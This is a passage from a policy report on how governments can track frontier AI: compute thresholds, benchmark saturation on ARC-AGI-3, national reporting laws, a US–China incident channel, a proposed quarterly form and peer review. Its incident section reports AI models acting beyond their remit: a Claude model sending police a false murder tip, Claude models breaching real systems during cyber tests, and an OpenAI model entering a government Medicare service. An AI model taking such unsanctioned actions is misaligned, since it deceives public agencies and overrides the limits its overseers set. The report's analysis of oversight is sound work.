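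| Estimate | Yearly factor | What took 10^26 FLOP, two years later | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho's calculation from small-scale experiments | 2.2 | 2×10^25 | 34 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.1×10^25 | 25 months |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4–5 | 4–6×10^24 | 17–20 months |
| Ho's best guess | 10 | 10^24 | 12 months |
| MIRI | 60 | 3×10^22 | 7 months |

The experiments behind the lowest figure are in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who trained small models with old and new methods. Most of the improvement came from two changes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM, and a 2022 correction changed the balance between model size and training data. Both changes help more as compute grows. The gain over an LSTM was about 6-fold at 10^15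 FLOP and 26-fold at 3×10^16.

The historical trend in algorithmic progress is easy to misread. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that if developers had adopted the Transformer and then only trained ever larger models, a researcher comparing them with LSTMs would still have measured steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody had invented anything new since. But Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiment above 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23, so their result is weak evidence about models trained with 10^26 FLOP.

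*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical post from February 2026, estimates that apart from the Transformer, better core algorithms have improved efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018. Its main check is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 and costs about 600 times less to train. The post attributes roughly 6-fold of that saving to cheaper hardware, 5-fold to algorithms, 2.5-fold to better use of the chips and 8-fold to better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the FLOP count, by a combined factor of 40 over seven years, or about 1.7 a year. The writer admits to never having trained language models, but the 600-fold saving doesn't depend on the guesses about its causes.

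*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives only weak support to the threefold rate for training. It finds that algorithmic efficiency cut the cost of a given benchmark score by about a factor of 3 a year, but that is the cost of running a model, not training it, and the sceptical post attributes most of the fall to distillation.

It matters more to a monitor who can use the gains than whether they come from algorithms or data. A small developer can copy a published algorithm, but it can't easily copy data that a rival paid experts to write, and it gains little from a method that works well only in huge training runs. A threshold may therefore keep covering small developers' dangerous models for longer than the leading companies' progress suggests. It still needs regular review, because even at the lowest rate in the table, the compute needed for a given capability halves in less than 11 months.

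### Capability without more pre-training

Changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. A model trained with 8×10^25 FLOP, just under a threshold of 10^26, might perform like one trained with 4×10^26 to 1.6×10^27.

Reinforcement learning has already made training compute a less reliable way to rank models. According to the research list in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. A monitor who tracked only training compute would have recorded GPT-5 as a step backwards. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop in compute, so the case doesn't show that large training runs no longer matter.

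Inference compute is harder to fit into a threshold because it can keep rising after training ends. A user can let a model reason for longer, have it attempt a problem many times, or divide a task among many copies. None of this changes the model's training compute. If a developer accurately reports 8×10^25 FLOP of training compute, that figure still doesn't show what someone could do by spending a million dollars on running the model.

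Measuring inference compute only partly solves the problem. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 17.5% on a test of unfamiliar games at its "low" reasoning setting and 62.7% at "max". The low run cost about $38,000 and the max run about $26,000, so total cost would have been a misleading guide to the result. Counting chips has a similar weakness. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown only 2.6-fold.

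Because distillation depends on a large teacher model, monitors can get some warning of what smaller models may later be able to do by watching the largest training runs. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears at 10^27 FLOP. If the compute needed to reach it falls threefold a year, monitors would have about 25 months before 10^26 FLOP was enough. If it falls tenfold a year, they would have 12 months. Distillation could shorten either period considerably.

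### When a test becomes too easy

ARC-AGI-3, the test on which GPT-6 Astra's settings mattered so much, is a set of simple video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells, presses a few keys or clicks on a cell, and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that each game had to be one that at least two of ten members of the public could finish on their first attempt. The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the model needed:

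level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)²

A model that takes as many actions as a typical successful human scores 100%, one that takes three times as many scores 11%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. The best score in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* was still only 0.43%. By September the top score was 99.9%. The table combines these results with the dated scores in ARC Prize's *Results*. It also includes OpenAI's own July test, from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the November scores quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

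| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That left almost no room for GPT-6.2 Astra to do better, and the two models look the same on the adapted scores. The standard scores still show an improvement of nearly 8 percentage points.

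The test was also uninformative at the bottom of its scale, so a monitor watching from March to May would have seen no sign of the coming rise in scores. The scoring formula made the rise look more sudden, because a model that cuts its actions from three times the human number to the human number gains 89 points. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing many more actions than people, even after learning to finish the games.

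Comparing a score from the standard setup with one from the adapted setup exaggerates progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% on the adapted setup with Sol's 7.8% on the standard one. The score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% on the standard setup and from 38.3% to 99.9% on the adapted one. Both increases are large, but smaller than the 13-fold jump those reports implied. The standard setup is better for comparing developers, though OpenAI objected that it put its models at a disadvantage. The adapted setup is a better guide to what customers can get from a model. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which is the right policy for any test that monitors use over several years.

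A test that no longer separates the leaders can still track everyone else. xAI's Grok 4.7 scored 10% in September, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 6% in October. If a later DeepSeek model reaches 60% on the standard setup, monitors can estimate how many months it is behind GPT-6 Astra. That estimate will be too low if DeepSeek has trained its model on similar games. The foundation believes this kind of training inflated scores on its two earlier tests. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 used the tests' colour code in its reasoning although nobody had given it the code.

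New tests can also arrive late. The original ARC-AGI test stayed hard for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for little more than one, and ARC-AGI-3 for less than six months. The next version isn't due until early 2027, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-6 Astra too good*. ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, which will both be much harder to score than a game with a fixed goal.

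### How old a report's figures are

The effect of a delay depends on how fast the quantity grows:

growth since the last figure = 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time in months)

If a quantity doubles every five months and a body reports on it every 18 months, the quantity grows about twelvefold between reports. If collecting and checking the data adds three months, the latest published figures are 21 months old just before the next report, and the true value is about 18 times higher.

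Some important quantities grow at roughly this rate. Capacity to run AI agents grows 4.6-fold a year, doubling every five and a half months, so an 18-month-old figure would be about ten times too low. Epoch AI also found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, which is eightfold over 18 months.

Readers can partly correct for this by projecting the old figure forward. But if they know only that the doubling time is between four and six months, an 18-month projection ranges from 8 to 23 times the original figure. Projection also fails when progress isn't smooth. An annual report on ARC-AGI-3 with data up to May 2026 would have given a top score of about 0.5% and remained the latest edition for eight months after GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9%.

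### Remedies and what they cost

An ageing threshold can be revised on a schedule, but it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Heim and Koessler give algorithmic progress as a reason to lower it, and a growing number of harmless models above it and a growing burden on small developers as reasons to raise it. Suppose that each year the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, a threshold that followed the largest runs would reach 1.6×10^27 after two years, while one that followed the compute needed for the original dangerous capability would fall to 1.1×10^25, which is 144 times lower. A single threshold can't track both, so a government that cares about both would do better with two, asking for a full report above the higher one and a brief notice above the lower.

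If the government publishes a formula for revising the threshold, such as dividing it by three every year, developers can plan ahead, but the formula may turn out to be badly wrong. Deciding each revision separately is more accurate but less predictable. Either way, changing the threshold makes the number of reported models hard to compare with earlier years, unless the government also publishes the count under the old threshold.

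A relative threshold, such as "the ten largest training runs of the year", needs no revision. It keeps the number of reports constant, which suits a small office with a fixed budget. But a developer can't know in advance whether it will be in the top ten, because that depends on rivals' secret plans. The number of reports also doesn't measure growth, though the size of the tenth-largest run does. Most importantly, the threshold rises with the frontier, so it is the worst choice for noticing when an old dangerous capability can be achieved with much less computing power.

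Using several indicators protects against the failure of any one of them. Suppose each of three indicators misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If crossing any one of them triggers a review, the system misses only about 3% of dangerous models but flags 27% of harmless ones. In practice it would miss more dangerous models, because indicators' errors often have the same cause. A distilled model, for example, can fall below limits on both compute and cost. Having several triggers also makes it harder for developers to predict whether one will apply to them. It makes comparison over time easier, provided evaluators run the old and new tests side by side for a while before dropping the old one.

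One could also use effective compute, which combines compute and algorithmic progress into a single figure. A model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP by methods three times as efficient as a chosen baseline would count as 1.5×10^26. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure. The result depends heavily on the yearly rate of algorithmic progress, which is disputed. Two years of progress would multiply the raw figure by 9 at a factor of 3 a year, but by 100 at a factor of 10.

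In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose applying rules to any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or compute exceeds a set amount, instead of basing the trigger on the model. They argue that single models are a poor target because risk increasingly comes from combinations of models and other software, and from the computing power used to run them. A company-based trigger would also cover distilled models, unreleased models and activities that involve no particular model, such as protecting algorithmic secrets.

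A trigger based on a company's spending is the most predictable of the remedies, because a company knows its own budget and only five to ten American firms were developing frontier systems in 2025. It also makes it easy to track the same company from year to year. But spending limits also go out of date. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A limit of $1 billion a year would have excluded it in 2023 and would now be about a fortieth of its annual rate. An outdated limit mostly covers too many companies, which is a safer error than missing the leaders. The more serious problem is that a spending limit would miss a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply, so a company-based trigger still needs to be paired with a model-based one.

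Unlike these changes, continuous reporting makes the figures arrive sooner. With monthly figures, a quantity that doubles every five months grows only 15% between reports. Developers would know exactly what to submit and when, but they would have to maintain the records all year and protect a steady stream of sensitive data. Figures released this often also need frequent corrections, so monitors should keep dated copies of each release to tell real changes from revised estimates.

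More frequent reports help only if the measurements are precise enough. Epoch AI's estimates of a data centre's power are typically within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. A quantity that doubles every five months takes about two and a half months to grow by that much, so monthly satellite estimates would often show more error than growth. Developers' own records are far more precise, so monthly or quarterly figures from them would make sense. Capabilities can jump between any two reporting dates, so it would be better to require a report within days of an important test result than to wait for the next deadline.

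## What developers report, and to whom

Developers' own records could supply most of the indicators described so far, but the reporting system determines whether the figures reach anyone who can use them. Such a system specifies who reports, what they report, when, to whom, and how much the public sees. A report can be due before training, during it, at release or after an incident.

Suppose a developer is about to start a training run of 2×10^26 FLOP. If the law requires confidential notice before training, the government has months to arrange tests, but only the government is informed. A public statement on the day of release lets rivals and independent researchers use the figure, but leaves no one time to prepare for the model.

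### Matching the recipient to the information

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their leading models "before and during training". They also promised to be open about how they did this, and to give trusted bodies, such as their home governments, the details that were too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, sets out what a company could report before a training run begins, including the expected dates, compute and capabilities, a description of the data, the location and size of the computing cluster, the security measures, and the names of the teams that will test the model.

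The best recipient depends on the information. A company loses little by publishing who will test the model and how many weeks they will have, since it usually names the testers after training anyway. It would do better to state publicly that its security meets its own commitments and tell only its government which precautions it has taken, because a full public description would help attackers.

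It is harder to decide who should receive dates and compute figures. Competitors could use them to guess when a model will come out and what it cost, but publishing them would also help many people who need to prepare for its release. Belfield mostly says that the drawbacks and benefits must be weighed, but does not weigh them. A reasonable compromise is to give the government exact figures and the public rounded ones. Reporting to a government also avoids private exchanges between rivals, which could break competition law.

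The items are also more useful together, because a government can check them against each other. A run of 2×10^26 FLOP that lasts 90 days needs about 64,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation. If the developer says it has set aside 200,000 such chips for the run, the government should ask what the others are for. Belfield suggests the same kind of comparison between compute, duration, dataset size and expected capability. A government can make these comparisons only if one office receives all the items, which is a good reason not to split them among several agencies.

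Belfield considers reporting only to the public and to trusted actors such as the home government. This excludes foreign governments, as do most of the systems now in operation.

### The systems in operation

The EU's AI Act requires the earliest notice. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large runs in advance, so the notice is often due before training ends. They must also record how much compute they used and hand over the documentation if the Commission asks. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice send a fuller report on each model's risks around the time of release, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, but Meta refused.

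These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers for ignoring them began a year later. The duties apply to companies that put models on the EU market, so a developer may not have to report a model that it uses only for its own research.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of that gap. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its strictest rules apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer proposes. Since outsiders know so little about unreleased models, these could be the most valuable documents developers now file. But a summary of a risk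 assessment doesn't have to include test scores or the date when a model finished training. State law also exempts the summaries from public-records requests, so outsiders can't tell how informative they have been.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report with each new frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law applies to developers that pass 10^26 operations, but it doesn't require them to disclose their totals.

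New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates a specialist office in the state's Department of Financial Services to receive the reports.

The Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD has run for the G7 since February 2025, is voluntary. Companies answer a long questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers, which makes this the most open of the systems. It is also the least useful for tracking a build-up, because the questions cover a company's procedures rather than how many chips it has or what its newest model can do.

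Chinese rules in force since 2023 require a company to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China publishes lists of the registered services. The rules contain no compute threshold and exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the regulator has recently added requirements, including safety tests and protection against loss of control.

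The US Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISI, relies on agreements with developers. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. This arrangement is closer to testing than to reporting, and it can produce better evidence than a developer's own statement. But the companies can withdraw, and Lee and Hedlin put the centre's annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the UK's AISI.

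| System | Who reports | What | When | To whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP on the EU market | Notice of the model, compute on request, serious incidents | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to; after incidents | European Commission | A list of models, a summary of training data |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Model reports, summaries of internal risks, critical incidents | At release; every three months; within 15 days of discovering an incident | Office of Emergency Services | Model reports, and yearly incident totals from 2027 |
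| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much as in California | Much as in California | Incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Much as in California |
| Hiroshima framework | Any company that volunteers | Answers about risk management | Periodically | OECD | The answers |
| Chinese rules | Providers of public generative AI services | Security assessment, details of the algorithm | Before launch | Cyberspace Administration of China | A list of services |
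| US testing agreements | Companies that volunteer | Access to models | Before and after release | CAISSI | Whatever the centre publishes |

None of the six reporting arrangements requires a developer to report its installed compute, so even if all of them worked perfectly, a monitor would still depend on satellite images and sales figures to measure it. The reports also go to different offices and use different definitions, so nobody can add them up.

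The United States nearly adopted a broader reporting system. An executive order of October 2023 told companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations, the results of safety tests, and their largest computing clusters. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports that included plans for the next six months. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished the rule.

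### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries, have agreed to tell each other about some AI incidents. On 20 September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), the proposal left out American export controls on chips, which was sensible because that dispute could have made the proposal fail. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

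ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They match almost word for word, except that the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither passage defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November the governments had also not said publicly who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

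The lack of an agreed definition of an incident is more serious for AI than it would be for missiles. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) points out that the Cold War hotline of 1963 worked because Washington and Moscow both understood what a nuclear incident was. If an American model under test broke into a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing might see it as an attack, while the developer saw it as a fault in the test environment that it had not yet reported.

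The older US–China hotlines are a discouraging precedent. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that the two militaries' telephone link needs 48 hours' notice for a call. China didn't answer calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after American bombs hit its Belgrade embassy in 1999, or after a Chinese and an American aircraft collided in 2001. Staff on those lines also lack the expertise to explain what an AI model has done.

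Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no working criteria for when to escalate an AI incident beyond national authorities, and drew up a framework that countries could share while still responding under their own laws. One trigger in *Incident reporting*, a short proposal for the United States and China, is the disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour. The government concerned would then have 48 hours to send a summary of what failed, whether it had contained the problem, what harm resulted and what it would do next. According to the proposal, reporting would probably be most feasible if it were voluntary, confidential and free of penalties. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, argue that such arrangements last when meetings are regular and the scope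 stays narrow. Their model is the two countries' military talks on safety at sea.

The November talks settled little of this in public. Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account, reports that Xi called for more communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention the channel.

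The most specific result was on weapons, where Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. A monitor would also have nothing to count under such an agreement.

The Americans want the dialogue to stay small. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The two governments could still exchange information under that limit, but it probably rules out regular reports to an international body.

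### What the channel could carry

Lizzi Lee, who studies the Chinese economy at the Asia Society Policy Institute, and AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin raise a more basic objection. They argue that neither government can share information about incidents until it receives some, and that neither country's leading developers currently provide what the channel would need.

No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Bills that would require this, including the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The White House accord doesn't require companies to report to regulators either. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force is designing ways for companies to report AI incidents to the government, but it isn't a regulator, so another body would have to make reporting mandatory.

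China's government, by contrast, has broad power over technology companies and has already sent officials to AI laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. But it divides oversight among several ministries and agencies, and has no specialist centre like CAISI. Many of the people who could judge a frontier model's risks work at private research institutes, which can't demand access to a company's best models or internal records.

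This objection is a strong reason not to expect much from the channel soon, but a weaker reason not to open it. Washington can already learn of some incidents, because SB 53 lets California pass incident reports to the federal government and companies sometimes tell the White House about incidents voluntarily. The channel would also be useful for asking questions. If Beijing noticed an intrusion that seemed to come from an American company, it could ask Washington, which could call the company. To do this, Washington needs a list of developers and a contact at each who will answer, which is much less than a national reporting system.

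But a channel for questions works only when the victim notices, and a new dangerous capability has no victim until someone uses it. Lee and Hedlin therefore want the United States to require testing of frontier models, and China to have one regulator set out what companies should report while technical bodies develop the tests. They also point to a framework from the Chinese developer Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI, which sorts models into green (safe to publish in full), yellow (release in stages or with restricted access) and red (hold back until reviewed). A government could easily share a model's colour, since doing so would reveal nothing about how the model works.

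### The false police tip

Anthropic's report of 9 October 2026 shows how reporting works when no law clearly requires it. It described cases in which Claude models, during tests and internal use, had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by government agencies. In the best-known case, the company had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

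The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model sent police the false tip on 18 July, Anthropic found out on 28 September, and Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The police had filed the tip as spam and never passed it to investigators. They called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" it unacceptable.

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and nine more to tell the police, a total delay of 81 days. Reporting deadlines usually start at discovery, so even a requirement to report immediately would have left a delay of 72 days. If the law had covered the case, Anthropic would have met California's 15-day limit but missed New York's 72-hour limit.

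These laws probably wouldn't have covered this event. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, though it includes some cases of a model deceiving its developer. The EU's definition of a serious incident is also mainly about serious harm. A message in a spam folder meets neither definition, but it shows that a model could act on a public agency's website without its developer noticing for ten weeks. A monitor would want to know that before a more capable model did something worse.

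Anthropic was also slow to detect other incidents. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported the company's earlier disclosure, on 30 July, that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. On 23 July, Anthropic began a review of more than 141,000 records, which found three incidents dating back to April, each at a different organisation. The review covered cybersecurity tests, which may be why it missed the false tip, sent five days before the review began.

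OpenAI had a similar case in June, when one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Although this was an international incident, it would not be reported through a US–China channel because it involved the US and Australia.

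Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* reports that in the Philadelphia case, Anthropic published an embarrassing failure that nobody outside the company had noticed, told the White House and each agency involved, and said it would report new cases as it found them. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic deserves some credit for this, but the case is limited evidence that voluntary reporting works, because outsiders cannot see the cases that other developers have kept quiet about or never looked for. A company that searches its records thoroughly will report more incidents than a careless one, and may get worse press for it. A count of incidents is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also says how many records it checked.

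### A quarterly report that several countries could accept

A common form could close some of these gaps without a treaty. Each government would collect the form from its own developers, by law or by agreement, and send a less detailed version to the other governments taking part. No international body would have to receive anything, which might satisfy Kratsios. The two governments could exchange these versions under a non-binding statement like the one between Britain and Norway.

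The form should ask only for what a developer already knows. Every extra field also gives some government a reason to refuse, so the draft below has only nine. The entries describe an invented developer.

| Field | Example entry for the home government | What other governments receive |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Company, subsidiaries covered, executive who signs | Company A and two subsidiaries; chief scientist | The same |
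| 2. Installed compute at the end of the quarter, owned and rented | 310,000 H100-equivalents, by country | A range: 250,000–500,000 |
| 3. Largest training run under way or finished in the quarter | 2×10^26 FLOP: 1.4×10^26 pre-training, 5×10^25 reinforcement learning, 10^25 synthetic data | The total and the month the run began |
| 4. Any run planned within six months with at least three times the compute of the largest so far | Yes, starting in February | Yes or no |
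| 5. Best model, released or not | Finished training in September; solved 4 of 10 runs on an agreed hacking test; yellow | The same |
| 6. Best released model | Finished training in March; solved 1 of 10; green | The same |
| 7. Use of AI in research | 3 agent-workdays per human workday | Higher, lower or unchanged since last quarter |
| 8. Incidents discovered in the quarter | One; happened 18 July, discovered 28 September, victim told 7 October; 140,000 records checked | The same, without technical details |
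| 9. Changes in method, corrections to earlier forms | Now counts rejected synthetic data | The same |

Field 2 covers what all six existing systems leave out. It includes rented chips, because otherwise OpenAI and Anthropic would appear to have very little computing power. Developers report a range, which is imprecise but still shows a trend. If a developer's compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's computing capacity does, it doubles in about nine months and moves up to the next range about every third form.

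The home government can also check field 3 against field 2. At 40% utilisation, 310,000 H100-equivalents could perform just under 10^27 FLOP in 90 days with 16-bit numbers. A run of 2×10^26 FLOP would take about a fifth of that, leaving plenty for customers and experiments. If the next form showed a run of 2×10^27 FLOP begun and finished within the quarter on the same chips, one of the two entries would have to be wrong. If a developer falsified both entries consistently, only outside checks could catch it.

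Field 3 is itemised so that each government can apply its own counting rules. Field 4 covers planned runs, reviving the most useful part of the abandoned American rule. A "yes" gives other governments up to six months to ask about the run, and it reveals much less than an exact start date would. If plans change, the developer can correct the answer in field 9.

Fields 5 and 6 show how far a developer's internal models are ahead of its public ones. In the example, the internal model succeeds in four times as many runs as the public one, but each model had only ten runs, so the difference could easily be luck. The developer would have to attach the test conditions, or the scores would mean little. The colours come from the Z.ai–Concordia framework and are included so that a government does not have to interpret a score by itself. But a developer chooses its own colour, so the score is better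 evidence.

Field 7 is the weakest because agent-workdays don't measure useful work, and the ratio can rise just because running agents gets cheaper. Developers can count agent-workdays easily, so the field is worth including until governments agree on a better measure.

The three dates in field 8 would have made Anthropic's 72-day detection gap obvious, and the number of records checked would show how thoroughly a developer had looked. The field should cover any unauthorised or unintended action on a system outside the developer's control, whether or not it did harm. This would include the false tip, the Medicare case and the three earlier intrusions. It might also include many trivial cases, but three incidents in 141,000 records is a manageable number. Developers should list incidents by date of discovery. If they listed them by date of occurrence, an incident committed in July but found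 in October would belong on a form they had already filed.

A quarterly form is too slow for emergencies. An incident that could hurt people in another country, or a sudden jump in scores on a dangerous-capability test, should be reported within hours or days through a channel like the US–China one and recorded later in field 8.

Britain, Norway and other countries that already exchange information on AI risks could probably accept all nine fields. Few of them have frontier developers, so they would receive much more information than they gave. In return, they could offer figures on the data centres they host, which would help to trace rented chips.

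The United States and China are much harder to persuade. Washington would need a federal law or new agreements with its developers to fill in most of the form, though California's quarterly summaries could include fields 5 to 8 if the state and the companies agreed on a format. Beijing would probably refuse field 2 first, because of the risk of sanctions. The two governments could start with field 1 (company names) and field 8 (an incident log), since they have already agreed in principle to exchange news of incidents. They would learn almost nothing about a build-up, but each government would have to start collecting the information that Lee and Hedlin say it lacks.

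## Peer review between developers and between governments

A developer that fills in a quarterly form still runs its own tests and chooses its own colour. Other developers, or experts from other governments, could examine its answers. In peer review, members of a group examine another member under an agreed procedure, usually without penalties. Pagani writes in *Peer Review*, a study of the practice at the OECD, that it aims to help the reviewed state improve its policies, adopt good practices and comply with agreed standards.

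A peer reviewer comes by invitation, examines how an organisation works, and can expect a review in return. A company pays an outside auditor to compare its conduct with a fixed standard. An inspector has a legal right to enter without the owner's consent. An academic referee judges a manuscript, often anonymously, to help an editor decide whether to publish it.

### The procedure

Suppose companies B and C review how Company A decides whether a model is safe to release. A full review has seven steps:

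1. Company A assesses itself by answering a standard questionnaire about its tests and release decisions.
2. B and C send questions, for example why A gave a yellow rating to a model that solved 4 of 10 hacking runs.
3. Their staff visit A, interview employees and read records.
4. The reviewers and a permanent secretariat draft a report, and A corrects factual errors.
5. All the members discuss the draft with A's managers in the room.
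6. The group publishes the report or a summary, or gives it to A alone.
7. A year or two later, the reviewers check what A has done about their recommendations.

Most of the pressure comes from the discussion and follow-up, when A's managers have to explain themselves to people who understand the work. A group that ends its review at publication loses much of that pressure.

### Three working models

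The OECD's Development Assistance Committee, a group of governments that give foreign aid, has the mildest peer review of the three. According to the OECD, the committee had 24 members in 2011 and aimed to review each one every four years. But it reviewed five a year, a rate also given in *The judgement of their peers* (Jorgensen and Davies, 2012), so a full round would have taken nearly five years. Reviewers examine a government's aid policies, budgets, institutions and fieldwork. Governments that ignore their advice face no sanction.

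Members cooperate partly because each takes a turn as reviewer, and partly because an aid ministry can use a critical report in arguments with its own finance ministry. Political scientists have found signs that such reviews influence governments, for example by spreading ideas. The effect is hard to isolate, since a government may readily accept advice to do what it already planned. In a speech on the Australian Treasury's website (2019), a former vice-chair of another OECD review committee said the method requires trust, shared information, enough skilled staff, and legitimacy. He added that neighbouring countries may trust each other more but may also have old grievances.

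The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, also operates without a treaty. Experts from other governments visit a country and rate both its laws and how well they work. The FATF publishes their report and puts countries with serious gaps on a "grey list". It can't fine anyone, but banks check customers from listed countries more closely and some investors avoid those countries. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

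Governments work hard to avoid that. After a critical evaluation in 2021, South Africa passed two new laws in December 2022. It went on the list anyway two months later, and left it in October 2025 after completing 22 agreed actions. This is good evidence that the reviews change laws, but weaker evidence that they reduce money laundering, which is much harder to measure.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is the closest precedent for AI developers because its members are companies. Operators founded it in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Engineers from other plants spend a few weeks reviewing a site, and WANO keeps their report confidential so that staff will speak openly. Operators cooperate because an accident at one plant can turn the public and regulators against all of them.

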